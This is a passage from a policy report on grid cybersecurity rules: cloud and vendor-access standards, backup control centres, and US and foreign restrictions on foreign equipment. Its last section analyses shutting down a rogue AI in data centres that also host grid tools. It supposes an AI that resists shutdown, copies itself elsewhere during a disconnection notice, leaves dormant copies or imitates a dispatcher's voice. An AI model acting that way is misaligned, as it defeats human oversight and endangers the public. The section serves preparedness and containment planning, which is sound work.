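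Alrich, who wants utilities to be able to use the cloud soon, is the best-known critic. In *What I am proposing for cloud "regulation"* (Energy Central, November 2025), he argued that the team's approach was wrong because it would probably never finish the many tasks it had taken on.

The schedule for the virtualization standards supports his point about time. They will become mandatory almost four years after NERC submitted them, and the first companies could adopt them after about 28 months. If NERC submitted the cloud standards at the end of 2027 and they moved at the same pace, early adopters could start in the spring of 2030, and the standards would become mandatory at the end of 2031. Suppliers that are ending support for on-site products will do so before then. However, the team went from a white paper to four drafts in about seven months, faster than on its first attempt. Morgan Lewis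 still expects the proposal to change substantially.

Delay in replacing the old standards has one advantage. While they keep large control centres out of the cloud, NERC has time to decide what a company must be able to do when the cloud fails.

### The Energy Department's cloud profile

On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published its *Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile*, which helps electricity, oil and gas companies decide whether and how to use cloud services to support their operational technology. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), a guide to the profile by the consultant Patrick Miller, describes it as 244 pages long and voluntary.

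The profile covers companies that run their own control software on computing rented from a public cloud, and companies that buy a finished service from a supplier, which may itself rent from another company's cloud. In both cases the company has to establish which security duties have passed to the provider, who holds the password for each connection, and what to do about dependencies it can't see further up the supply chain.

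The department divides the work into four steps: Evaluate, Plan, Implement and Maintain. Evaluate ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and it is legitimate to conclude that no change is needed for now. The department does not assume that the cloud suits every use, which is unusual given that the working group included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, alongside utilities, pipeline companies and national laboratories.

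The step would be a good time to examine fallback. The operator with four wind and solar sites, for instance, should not go ahead until an engineer has made sure that a lost signal won't shut down all four at once.

Most of the document lists risks and safeguards under the headings of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Fifty-six of those headings include controls that are the cloud provider's responsibility, and Miller recommends giving that list to a supplier before signing a contract. A small utility could do this with little effort, and the department offers free help with using the profile.

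The profile sets no requirements, so it doesn't require control to continue when the host is lost. It also doesn't settle whether NERC's rules allow a company to use the cloud. It states that it is not for regulatory use, and its body mentions the CIP standards only once, in connection with incident reporting. A power company could complete all four steps, decide to go ahead, and still violate the CIP standards.

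### Two control centres and one cloud

NERC's EOP-008 is the rule that comes closest to requiring an independent control path, though it is not a cyber security standard. Currently in its second version, it deals with the loss of a control centre and applies to organizations that oversee the grid across a region, balance supply and demand, or operate the high-voltage lines.

Each of these organizations needs a plan for meeting its duties if its main control centre stops working, and the backup must take over fully within two hours. The plan must cover the backup's software, data links, voice communications, power supply and security. Regional overseers need an actual backup control centre, while the others may contract out the backup service if certified operators staff it. Once a year, each organization must time the switch and run on the backup for at least two hours.

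This duty is much stronger than any in Order No. 919. The organization must be able to keep controlling the grid if it loses its main control centre for any reason, and must demonstrate this every year.

EOP-008 also requires that the main and backup functions not depend on each other. This test made sense when each centre had its own computers in its own building, but it works poorly for shared hosting, where two centres can be independent of each other and still rely on the same third party.

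| Main centre | Backup centre | Does one depend on the other? | What could stop both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers | Own servers, managed separately | No | A flaw in software that both use |
| Own servers | Own servers, managed from the same console | No | A wrong command or stolen password at the console |
| Own servers | Virtual machines in a cloud | No, if sign-in and links to substations are separate | Loss of a telephone carrier that serves both |
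| One region of a cloud | Another region of the same cloud | No | A fault across the whole provider, or a closed account |

So both centres could apparently run on one cloud without violating the wording of that requirement. The yearly test wouldn't reveal this shared dependence, because staff would switch off the main centre while the cloud provider kept running.

An auditor could read the standard more strictly and conclude that the company has no valid plan. The plan has to work when the main centre is lost, and a cloud failure that took down the main centre would also take down a backup in the same cloud. This argument is reasonable, but the auditor would have to rule on an event that hasn't happened, against a company that has passed its test every year. The company would reply that the regions are separate and that the provider has never lost two at once.

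Suppose that each centre, including its hosting, is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together for about 30 seconds a year. If one in ten of the provider's failures reaches both regions, the figure rises to roughly 53 minutes, about a hundred times as long, even though the company would still look well protected on paper.

For now, the CIP standards unintentionally prevent a grid operator from putting its main and backup control centres on one cloud provider. The organizations that EOP-008 covers generally run medium- and high-impact control centres, and they can't prove compliance if they run them in a cloud. The 100-series would remove that barrier, since its purpose is to permit cloud use with appropriate controls. EOP-008 would then be the only one of these texts that could prevent this. NERC could close the gap with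 a sentence that bars the primary and backup functions from depending on each other or on the same outside service. It already has a similar rule in TOP-001, its standard for transmission operators, which requires redundant and diversely routed equipment for exchanging live data inside the main control centre.

EOP-008 doesn't apply to companies that only run power plants, so it doesn't cover the operators that have already moved to the cloud. A wind and solar company with a cloud control centre has no duty under the standard to keep a backup. The reasoning was presumably that losing sight of one company's plants does less harm than losing the control room for a whole transmission network. That is less convincing for a company that controls 1,600 MW from one place, which is more than half of the 3,000 MW loss that continental Europe sizes its reserve to cover.

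Amending EOP-008 would be easier than solving the larger problem Alrich raised, that many companies using the same cloud application could all lose their view of the grid at once. A company knows where its own two control centres run, so it can comply with a rule to keep them apart, and an auditor can check. It usually doesn't know which provider its neighbours use, and no company breaks a rule when they all pick the same one. NERC could at least ask every company where its control software runs and publish the totals by provider, which would show how much generation one outage could leave unsupervised.

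## Rules on vendor remote access and foreign suppliers

A power company can keep both its control centres in its own buildings and still depend on the firms that maintain its turbines, relays and batteries remotely. Some rules govern suppliers' remote connections, some govern purchasing, and some exclude suppliers because of where they are based or manufacture.

| Rule | What it controls | What it applies to | Status in December 2026 |
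|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-005 | Vendor connections | High-impact grid systems, and medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach | In force |
| CIP-003-9 | Vendor connections | Low-impact grid systems | In force since 1 April 2026 |
| CIP-003-11 | All remote connections | Low-impact grid systems | Approved, not yet mandatory |
| CIP-013 | Purchasing | High- and medium-impact grid systems | In force, with changes due in about May 2027 |
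| Executive Order 14421 | Supplier's country | Grid equipment at 69 kV and above | Signed, with rules due by 24 December 2026 |
| FCC Covered List | Place of manufacture | New models of grid-connected inverter | In force since July 2026 |
| Texas law of 2021 | Supplier's country | Contracts that give access to critical infrastructure | In force |
| Lithuanian law of 2024 | Supplier's country | Remote access to solar, wind and storage above 100 kW | In force |
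| EU proposal of 2026 | High-risk suppliers | Critical sectors, including energy | Proposed |

### Seeing a vendor's connection and cutting it

Since October 2020, CIP-005, NERC's standard on network perimeters, has required companies to be able to tell which vendors are connected to their more important systems and to disable those connections. This covers both an engineer who logs in to examine a fault and a supplier's server that exchanges data with a machine automatically.

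The standard requires a company to have a way to see and end a vendor's remote session, for example if a relay maker's support account starts changing settings at three in the morning. It sets no time limit for either step, so an auditor can confirm that the method exists without learning whether the night shift would use it before the settings had changed.

Owners of small power plants and substations had no duty to control vendor remote access until this year. CIP-003-9 now requires them to have at least one method for identifying that access, one for disabling it, and one for detecting malicious traffic over it. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* explains that the rule applies to nearly everything outside the stricter standards, including generating plants of 75 MVA (roughly 75 MW) and above. FERC approved it in March 2023, and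 owners had three years to prepare because many scattered sites needed new equipment. NERC's examples of acceptable ways to disable access include unplugging an Ethernet cable. Owners that give vendors no remote access have much less to do, which is a small incentive to manage without it.

These sites matter because one supplier may have remote access to many of them. Forty 75 MVA plants could each be classed as low impact, yet together they total about 3,000 MW, the sudden loss that continental Europe sizes its reserve to cover.

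FERC gave the same reason for approving the next version, CIP-003-11, on 19 March 2026. According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), a coordinated attack on low-impact sites could do far more damage than the loss of any one of them, and an intruder could use a small site to reach a larger one. Owners will have to authenticate all remote users, protect their sign-in details in transit, and look for malicious messages in all traffic to and from the site, not just the vendors' traffic. The order took effect on 26 May, which started the preparation period. If owners get 36 months again, they will have to comply from July 2029.

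Compliance is fairly cheap. FERC expects each of 1,673 American companies to spend about $15,000 on paperwork over three years. It expects the 406 small companies to spend another $19,000 each on implementing the controls.

Two members of the public opposed approving the standard without changes. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, as evidence that intruders stay in a network when nobody has to respond. Michael Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and a requirement to segment networks. FERC answered that low-impact owners already need an incident response plan, and that NERC was preparing better guidance on those plans. That is a fair answer about intruders, but a response plan can be complete without covering how to run the plant after staff cut off the manufacturer's remote access.

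### Checking suppliers before buying

CIP-013 applies earlier, when a company plans a purchase for its high- or medium-impact systems. The company needs a written plan for assessing the risks of a vendor's products and services. The plan must also cover notice of incidents at the vendor, coordinated responses to them, notice when a vendor's employee should lose access, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, checks that software is genuine, and control of the vendor's remote access.

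The standard does not cover the actual terms of the contract or whether the vendor keeps to them. A company can therefore comply even if it asks for notice of vulnerabilities and does not get it. This is realistic for a small utility whose supplier won't negotiate, but it limits how much protection the purchase process can provide.

The standard also focuses mainly on purchase, but suppliers can change afterwards. Omnik's customers, for example, ended up with Solarman, which nobody had assessed for them.

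In September 2025 FERC issued Order No. 912, which directs NERC to address weaknesses in how companies identify, reassess and respond to supplier risks. According to FERC, the new or revised standards will also cover certain network-connected equipment that the supply-chain rules had left out, such as a printer or file server that shares a protected network with a critical system but isn't critical itself. NERC has 18 months from the order's effective date, until about May 2027, to submit the standards, which FERC must then approve.

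The new duty to reassess suppliers could help companies plan fallbacks. A company that reviews a supplier every few years could check each time which operations would stop if it lost that supplier, but nothing in FERC's summary requires this.

### What NERC means by aggregation of control

A supplier that runs equipment for many owners can control more of the grid than any one owner does. NERC and its regional bodies use the term "aggregation of control" for cases like this, where one organization or system controls many sites that the rules might otherwise count separately.

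*Grid Transformation*, an article by Georgoulis for the regional body Texas RE, describes a rise in aggregation and in the use of third-party services in daily operations. Georgoulis therefore suggests that companies consider including a vendor's own systems when they review their impact ratings under CIP-002, which they must do at least every 15 months.

If three owners, each with 600 MW of wind, hire the same company to run their turbines from a single control room, that room controls 1,800 MW. This exceeds the 1,500 MW threshold for medium impact, though each owner alone would rate its systems low. In 2025, FERC's auditors found that companies had made a related mistake by undercounting small generators when rating their control centres.

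NERC's 2027 oversight plan, dated November 2026, lists the risks that regional bodies should put first in their audits. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that aggregation of control has moved from a heading about the changing grid to one about security, alongside remote connections and supply chains. The plan also adds the periodic review of impact ratings to its priority requirements. It creates no new duty, and auditors need not examine every item at every company.

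A correct rating would help with security by bringing the three owners' shared control room under CIP-005's vendor rules, among many others. The room would still not be required to have a backup, because EOP-008 doesn't cover companies that only run power plants. If the room stopped working, all 1,800 MW would lose supervision.

### The August 2026 executive order

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid. The order is officially Executive Order 14421, but the White House first posted it as 14420, and some commentary still uses the earlier number.

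The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the Energy Secretary block a purchase, import or installation if the supplier has ties to a country under a US arms embargo or sanctions, or to another country the Secretary adds, and the transaction poses an undue risk, such as sabotage, malicious remote action or interrupted supply. Bonner (2026) counts 24 such countries in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*. Only China is generally understood to be a major supplier, according to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026).

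The order covers inverters, batteries, PLCs, protective relays and safety instrumented systems, along with the software, firmware, digital services, maintenance and remote-access capability that go with them. Trump's similar order of May 2020 did not address software and services and gave no authority over equipment already installed (Ampyx Cyber, *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026*, 2026).

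The purchase ban may have a large gap, because equipment counts as "foreign-produced" only if nobody manufactured, produced or assembled it in the United States. A battery assembled in Ohio that runs on Chinese control software would therefore seem to escape the ban, though the Energy Department may find a way to cover it. How the department defines "foreign-produced" is one of the main open questions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026).

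The Secretary may order owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect, replace or remove equipment already in place, and may set conditions on its servicing and updates. Before ordering isolation or anything more drastic, the Secretary must consider the effect on reliability and safety, the availability of secure replacements, and the continuity of essential service.

The order has not blocked anything so far. Each ban depends on a finding by the Secretary, and the department's rules are due by 24 December "as needed". Ampyx Cyber suspects that this wording makes the deadline less firm than it looks. It also points out that the 2020 order never led to implementing rules. President Biden suspended that order in January 2021, and the emergency lapsed that May. The new emergency will end in August 2027 unless the president continues it.

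### Inverters built abroad

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted a month earlier and used a different test. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that threatens national security, and new models of listed equipment can't receive the authorization required for sale in the United States. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), a notice of 28 July, added inverters built abroad "regardless of the nationality of the producer". The government agencies behind the decision feared that foreign firms could use remote connections to switch the inverters off.

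Three weeks later the FCC narrowed the list to inverters that work in parallel with the grid. According to Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the FCC also widened the test for remote connections to include wired links and inverters that have a place to fit a communications part, even if none is installed. Inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit are exempt.

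The rule fits the problem awkwardly. It covers a German-built inverter that has a network port but runs for twenty years without being connected, yet it can exempt an American-built one that takes commands from its maker's cloud every day.

Inverter makers can apply for an exemption, but it depends on a commitment to US manufacturing rather than on security, according to Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026). Steptoe adds that applicants must disclose their ownership and where their software comes from. Stoel Rives also notes that listing the inverters restricted firmware updates for those already installed, so the FCC issued a waiver on the same day. Without the waiver, working inverters would have been cut off from security fixes.

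The FCC's measure is the only US one described here that clearly reaches household solar. NERC's standards and the executive order both leave out local distribution, where rooftop systems connect.

### Texas, Lithuania and the European Union

Texas's 2021 Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, which focuses on remote access, bars businesses and public bodies from signing contracts that would give companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia access to or control of critical infrastructure. But it exempts access that the customer allows for warranty and support. Suppliers commonly give those reasons for staying connected, so the exemption could cover many of the most important connections.

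Lithuania went further in November 2024, when its parliament blocked remote Chinese access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kW, according to the Reuters article on undocumented devices in inverters. New plants had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones from May 2026. A typical home system, at about 8 kW, falls far below the limit.

The EU has no binding equivalent yet. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and restrict them in critical sectors, including energy. The European Parliament and member governments must agree on the text and do not appear to have done so. SolarPower Europe, whose members sell and install the equipment, has recommended that control of large fleets of small systems stay in the EU or in places with equivalent security.

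### What the industry says about cost and supply

American companies mostly support the executive order's aim but dislike its method. Industry groups would rather see rules on what equipment can do than on where it comes from, according to Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*. Energy storage companies told Bonner much the same, on condition of anonymity. Many had asked the Energy Department to build on NERC's standards, which they already know, rather than write new technical ones.

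Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that manufacturers said the country of origin of software and digital products can be hard to establish. A single inverter's firmware may combine code from engineers in several countries with open-source components that have no clear country of origin.

Estimates of the cost vary because nobody knows how much equipment the rules will cover. Lawyers told Law360 (*Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos*) that compliance could make projects more expensive and slower to build. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order does not address compensation for owners who have to remove equipment. One person interviewed by the Deseret News (2026) expected no effect on electricity rates if the government restricted only inverters for wind, solar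 and batteries, because those are largely external to the utility. That may be right in the short run, but solar farm owners would still pay for new inverters and would try to recover the money in later contracts.

Utilities' earlier precautions and the Energy Department's assurances reduce the executive order's impact. An interviewee in Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* says utilities have avoided Chinese equipment for some time. Rocky Mountain Power, which serves Utah, began removing suspect equipment years ago. The Energy Department promises "a predictable path forward" for existing equipment and future purchases in its *CESER Holds Industry Engagement Webinar Covering Recent Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The department accepted comments until 9 October.

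A ban on new purchases could also stop an owner from replacing a failed part with an identical one. A solar farm with 200 inverters that loses four a year would have 10% less output after five years if no other maker's unit fitted. The order allows licences for transactions it would otherwise prohibit, and the department could use them to let owners build up a stock of spare parts. The Australian Signals Directorate already recommends such a stock in its advice on isolated operation.

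### Running without the supplier

None of the American rules requires an operator to show that its equipment works without the supplier. CIP-005 and CIP-003-9 come closest, because they require a company to be able to disable vendor access. A company can prove that by disabling one account for a minute in a drill. An owner whose turbine maker also operates the wind farm could comply fully and still have nobody to run the farm once the link was cut.

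CIP-013 has the same gap at the time of purchase. It requires buyers to assess the security risks of a vendor's products, but does not require them to ask whether the products contain a licence check like the one that stopped Deye's inverters.

| What happens | Do the vendor-access rules help? | Does excluding certain countries help? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a support engineer's password | Yes, if staff notice in time | Only if the engineer's employer is on the list |
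| A hostile government orders a maker to shut down its fleet | Somewhat, since each owner has to react separately | Yes, once the equipment or its remote link has gone |
| A trusted maker sends a faulty update | Hardly | No |
| A trusted maker closes its servers after a bankruptcy | No | No |
| A trusted maker locks machines in a contract dispute | No | No |

For the last three events, the operator needs equipment that keeps working without its maker and people who know how to run it.

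Lithuania's law comes closest to requiring operators to keep an independent way to run their equipment, though its aim was to keep Chinese companies out. The owner of a solar farm above 100 kW may keep its Chinese inverters but must run them without a connection to the manufacturer. The owner therefore learns during normal operation, rather than in an emergency, whether the equipment works without that connection. The law does not stop the owner from giving the same access to a Lithuanian service company and relying on it just as heavily.

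Regulators have reasons for not going further. Requiring companies to be able to run without suppliers would mean more staff at each site, and small companies must already each spend nearly $34,000 on CIP-003-11. Cutting off manufacturers also delays repairs and security fixes. FERC can also point to NERC's January 2026 roadmap, which lists third-party access and cloud-managed infrastructure among the risks NERC will work on. But a company could run the first stage of the water utility's test, a week without suppliers, at low cost and then spend money only on the machines that failed.

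The executive order gives the Energy Department a reason to collect this information. The Secretary has to weigh the continuity of essential service before telling anyone to disconnect equipment, and can't do that without knowing which machines can run without their makers. The department could ask owners to find out as part of the inventory the order already calls for. If it orders a disconnection without asking, it will learn which machines depend on their makers only when all of them are disconnected.

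### Dependence on trusted suppliers

Most of the outside services behind the failures between 2022 and 2025 came from companies that a rule excluding Chinese suppliers would have allowed. The American company Viasat owned the KA-SAT satellite when the attack cut off Enercon's turbines. CrowdStrike, AWS and Cloudflare are also American. Nordex, which cut its links to wind farms after a breach, is German.

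Excluding a supplier could even concentrate the risk. By the earlier estimate, Huawei can reach about 52 GW of rooftop solar in Europe. If four approved makers replaced those inverters in equal shares, each would gain 13 GW, more than four times the sudden loss that the continental reserve covers. A faulty update from any one of them could cause as large a loss as a deliberate attack by a hostile maker. Even with a dozen makers, each would gain a little over 4 GW, which is more than the reserve covers.

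Supporters of exclusion can reasonably reply that accidents strike at random, mostly when the grid has some slack, while a government that could command a maker's fleet would choose the worst hour. It might also strike several makers' fleets together, and it could combine the blackout with a military crisis. Deliberate control by a hostile state is therefore more dangerous than the same control by a friendly one, even though DNV reported no direct evidence of deliberate back doors in inverters. This danger justifies restricting remote control of fleets large enough to exceed the reserve. It is a weaker reason to ban devices that have no remote link or whose link the owner controls.

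Trust in a supplier also depends on where the buyer is. The Dutch companies Hubert discusses rely heavily on American clouds, and the Commission's proposal would help them only if the EU decided to treat American providers as high-risk, which seems unlikely. They would face the same outage whether a sanctions dispute or a broken database caused it.

The industry's preferred test, based on what equipment can do, would handle this better, though companies that buy cheap Chinese equipment have an obvious interest in proposing it. For every maker, a regulator could ask whether the maker can stop the machine remotely, whether the owner can remove that ability without losing the machine, and how many megawatts the maker could stop at once. A Chinese inverter that runs offline under its owner's control would do better on this test than an American one that needs its maker's cloud every morning,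 but neither the FCC's list nor the executive order, as written, would rank them that way.

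## Shutting down AI when the same data centres run control software

A government could also switch off a trusted supplier's data centres on purpose. If an AI system running there began to cause serious harm, cutting the power might be the fastest way to stop it, and the supplier's other customers would lose their services too. The worry about circular dependence, written out in full, has six steps:

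1. The most capable AI models run mainly in the data centres of a few large companies.
2. Some of those companies also host control software, sign-in services or security tools that grid and water operators use.
3. In an emergency, the authorities might have to switch off whole sites or regions because they couldn't isolate the AI in time.
4. Operators would then lose the hosted tools.
5. Some operators would struggle to keep power and water flowing without those tools.
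6. Leaders who expected this would hesitate, and the AI would run for longer.

At least one company, Microsoft, already does both kinds of hosting. It hosts the OpenAI models behind Rockwell's engineering assistant and runs Entra ID, the sign-in service that one Dutch company found it could not work without. The later steps depend on how much the authorities would have to switch off.

### The same company or the same building

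Two services from one company may run hundreds of miles apart, in which case cutting the power to one building would not affect the other service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, advises against housing important non-AI computing with AI chips, because unplugging the site would disrupt both. It raises shared sites as a possibility but doesn't say how common they are.

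Nobody appears to have published a list of buildings that hold both AI chips and hosted control software. AI chips need their own kinds of racks, cooling and networking, so the largest clusters probably sit in separate halls or on separate campuses. AI chips and control software are more likely to share a building where a cloud provider handles customers' everyday AI requests in the same region as their databases and sign-in services.

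Grid planners may be the first to find out which data centres run both AI and control software. In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asked them to collect what each large data centre is used for, with percentages where a site mixes AI training, ordinary computing and other uses. This would show which sites are mixed, but planners would still have to ask whether the ordinary computing includes SCADA servers.

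If a government blacked out Loudoun County, Virginia, to stop an AI in one building, operators elsewhere could lose their links to control software that was still running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research institute RAND, cites an estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through the county's data centres in 2016.

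### Switching off only the AI servers

The less the authorities have to switch off, the weaker the argument becomes.

| What they switch off | What happens to control software with the same host | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model, by a software command | It keeps running without the features that use the model | Staff have to trust the software that carries out the command |
| The AI servers only | The same | Staff have to know which power feeds serve those servers |
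| A whole site, including backup power | It stops there, but may restart in another region | The AI may restart elsewhere too |
| Every site that runs the model | It stops if no other site can take over | Many sites, perhaps in several countries |
| The internet | It may keep running where its users can't reach it | No single organization controls the internet |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging certain AI chips while the rest of the data centre keeps its power, with cameras or inspectors to confirm it. By that report's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW, so a 50 MW site could hold about 38,000 of them, or about 4,800 servers with eight chips each. Twenty technicians each unplugging one server a minute would need four hours. If the AI servers had their own labelled breakers, the job would take minutes.

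RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises AI developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. Separate breakers would be one such measure, and they are cheapest to install while a data hall is being built.

The redundancy that protects control software can also protect an AI from being shut down. Cloud providers keep a service running by restarting it in another region, and they can serve an AI model from several regions at once. Shutting down one region might therefore leave the model running, and shutting down all of them would also remove the places where a utility's SCADA server could restart.

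### Who can open the breaker

A large data centre draws power through a substation, and the local utility can usually cut the line that feeds it. It is harder to say whether the utility is allowed to do so to stop an AI, and whether that would stop the servers.

NERC is writing its first standards for data centres and other large computing sites, and FERC (2026) required it to file them by 31 December 2026. As of October, the standards would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, submitted its own that month (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

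*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes the August drafts. CLO-001 covers connection studies and data. CLO-002 would require data centre owners to follow operating instructions from grid operators. Grid and data centre operators would need a way to talk to each other and a way to detect when it fails, and data centre staff would train to take spoken instructions. CLO-003 covers recording equipment and protection settings.

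The drafts, as Meier describes them, would not give the utility its own breaker to disconnect a site. A grid operator would phone the data centre, and someone there would act. The May alert also suggests sending instructions through SCADA, but this isn't mandatory. A May presentation in *PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (Sreenivasachar, 2026) lists load shedding (cutting off customers to save the grid) and critical infrastructure protection under "Phase 2 & Beyond?", so a rule about breakers could still come later.

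Operating instructions exist to keep the grid stable. A grid operator would have doubtful legal authority to use one to stop an AI model if the grid had no shortage or overload.

Texas has gone further with a 2025 state law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which sets rules for customers of 75 MW or more. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* requires utilities to install any equipment needed to curtail a large customer's power use during load shedding before that customer connects. For data centres that connect beside existing power plants, Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a "kill switch" controlled by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. These measures are meant for electricity shortages, but the hardware would also be in place in an AI emergency.

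Even a full disconnection from the grid may leave the servers running on backup generators. The Texas law lets ERCOT tell a large customer either to curtail its demand or to run its own backup generators. White & Case reports that, in one case, the state's regulator ruled that a data centre load belonging to the developer Crusoe must disconnect completely from the ERCOT system when told to in a transmission emergency. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice where practicable. That notice is reasonable for a grid shortage, but it would also give an AI system an hour to copy itself elsewhere.

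After a fault on one power line on 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid, and PJM's load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Nobody had ordered the disconnection; the data centres' own equipment reacted to the disturbance. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) explains that a data centre can respond to a grid fault by moving part of its demand to local storage. If the Virginia sites did that, anyone trying to stop an AI there would also have had to shut off the batteries and any generators.

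If all of that 3,800 MW had been at 50 MW sites, there would have been 76 of them. One dispatcher spending three minutes on each call would have needed nearly four hours to reach them all.

Switching off that much demand also disturbs the grid. *From Grid to Chip* says that frequency and local voltage can rise when a data centre suddenly disconnects, and that a rapid reconnection can push both down. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* also warns against large loads increasing their consumption too quickly as they return to normal. PJM brought the July imbalance back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. During an AI shutdown, grid operators might have to manage a similar surplus while losing some of their own hosted tools.

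### How much harm a shutdown would do

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* looks at single sites. Vermeer instead considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity, and examines only three responses that the United States could attempt alone and quickly.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They might do more harm to the power grid than to computers inside buildings, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for an attack.

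Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the 12 organizations that run the root servers of its address system are headquartered in the United States, and most address lookups would probably fail within a day of those servers stopping. A capable AI might not need the servers, but people would. Vermeer lists industrial control systems among the functions that depend on the internet. Without preparation, the economic harm from a shutdown would be massive.

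The third option, using specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI, is speculative, and those programs could also get out of control. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. The study leaves out cutting power to data centres because it lacks global reach, but Vermeer expects it to be a better choice where the authorities know which sites to target. A utility that could run for a few days without an outside network would cope with a targeted power cut far more easily than with an internet shutdown.

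*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that leaders are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, so investment in backup power, food supply and medicines indirectly reduces the danger from AI. This is an argument rather than a finding. The research field is also small, and Gruetzemacher was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper.

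Fallbacks can justify shutting down a suspect AI sooner. Suppose that an AI left running would do $100 billion of damage if it is dangerous, and that a shutdown costs $10 billion. A leader who weighs only the expected cost would shut it down once the chance of danger passed 10%. If fallbacks cut the cost of the shutdown to $1 billion, the threshold drops to 1%. If the estimated chance of danger starts at 1% and doubles every day, the fallbacks bring the decision forward by more than three days.

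A lower threshold also means more false alarms. Of 100 shutdowns ordered at a probability of exactly 1%, about 99 would turn out to be unnecessary, and operators who had been through several might resist the next one. Good fallbacks help here too, because each unnecessary shutdown does a tenth as much harm.

### An accident, a hostile state, or an AI that resists

An accident, an attack by a hostile state and an AI that resists shutdown would make different demands on operators.

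| Emergency | Who could switch the AI off | How long operators might lose hosted services | Existing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, such as AI agents that react to one another too fast for people to follow | The company, usually by software | Hours or days | Recovery plans and backup control centres |
| Hostile state that attacks the host or misuses its AI | The company, unless the attackers have locked it out | Weeks or months | Isolation guidance such as CI Fortify |
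| AI that resists shutdown | People at the breakers, if it has not spread | Until people have removed every copy | Apparently none for utilities |

Government agencies wrote isolation guidance such as CI Fortify mainly with hostile states in mind. Much of that preparation would also help in an AI shutdown, since a pump station that can run alone will work without the cloud, whatever caused the outage. The guidance doesn't cover AI models inside the plant, or the possibility that the government itself has shut off the operator's supplier.

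Gruetzemacher argues that accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. An AI that works against people calls for deliberate, increasingly drastic steps. The most severe class of steps includes shutting down power and production, and accepts catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. An operator's fallback might then have to work without grid electricity.

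A resisting AI could also make the outage much longer. Gruetzemacher warns that it might leave dormant copies on other devices, so restoring power before removing them could restart the emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. After that, switching off cloud regions would leave operators without their tools and would not end the danger.

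The authorities may not know at first which emergency they face. In a 2025 RAND exercise, people playing the US president's advisers had to respond to a cyberattack and didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until about a week later in game time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies correct attribution as a key need. Operators should therefore plan for losing hosted services without an explanation.

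### Keeping some control paths free of AI

Gruetzemacher proposes a way for people to physically shut down energy infrastructure quickly, and hardware that makes autonomous machines act only on commands with a valid cryptographic signature. Both rely on physical or mathematical limits that even a far more intelligent system could not get around. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests circuit breakers for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, where AI systems might set off a chain of failures.

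No published proposal appears to specify which control paths should stay free of AI. A regulator could begin with the path from the official who orders a shutdown to the breakers and generators of each large data centre, and the path grid operators use to balance supply and demand while those sites shut down.

NERC's drafts would supply part of the first path, because they require people to be able to talk to each other. But a phone call is a weak safeguard against an AI that can imitate a dispatcher's voice, and the phone system may run in a cloud. A radio link and codes on paper would cost little. They would also help during an attack by a hostile state, which makes them easier to justify to a utility that thinks an AI resisting shutdown is far-fetched.

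### The case that the problem is small today

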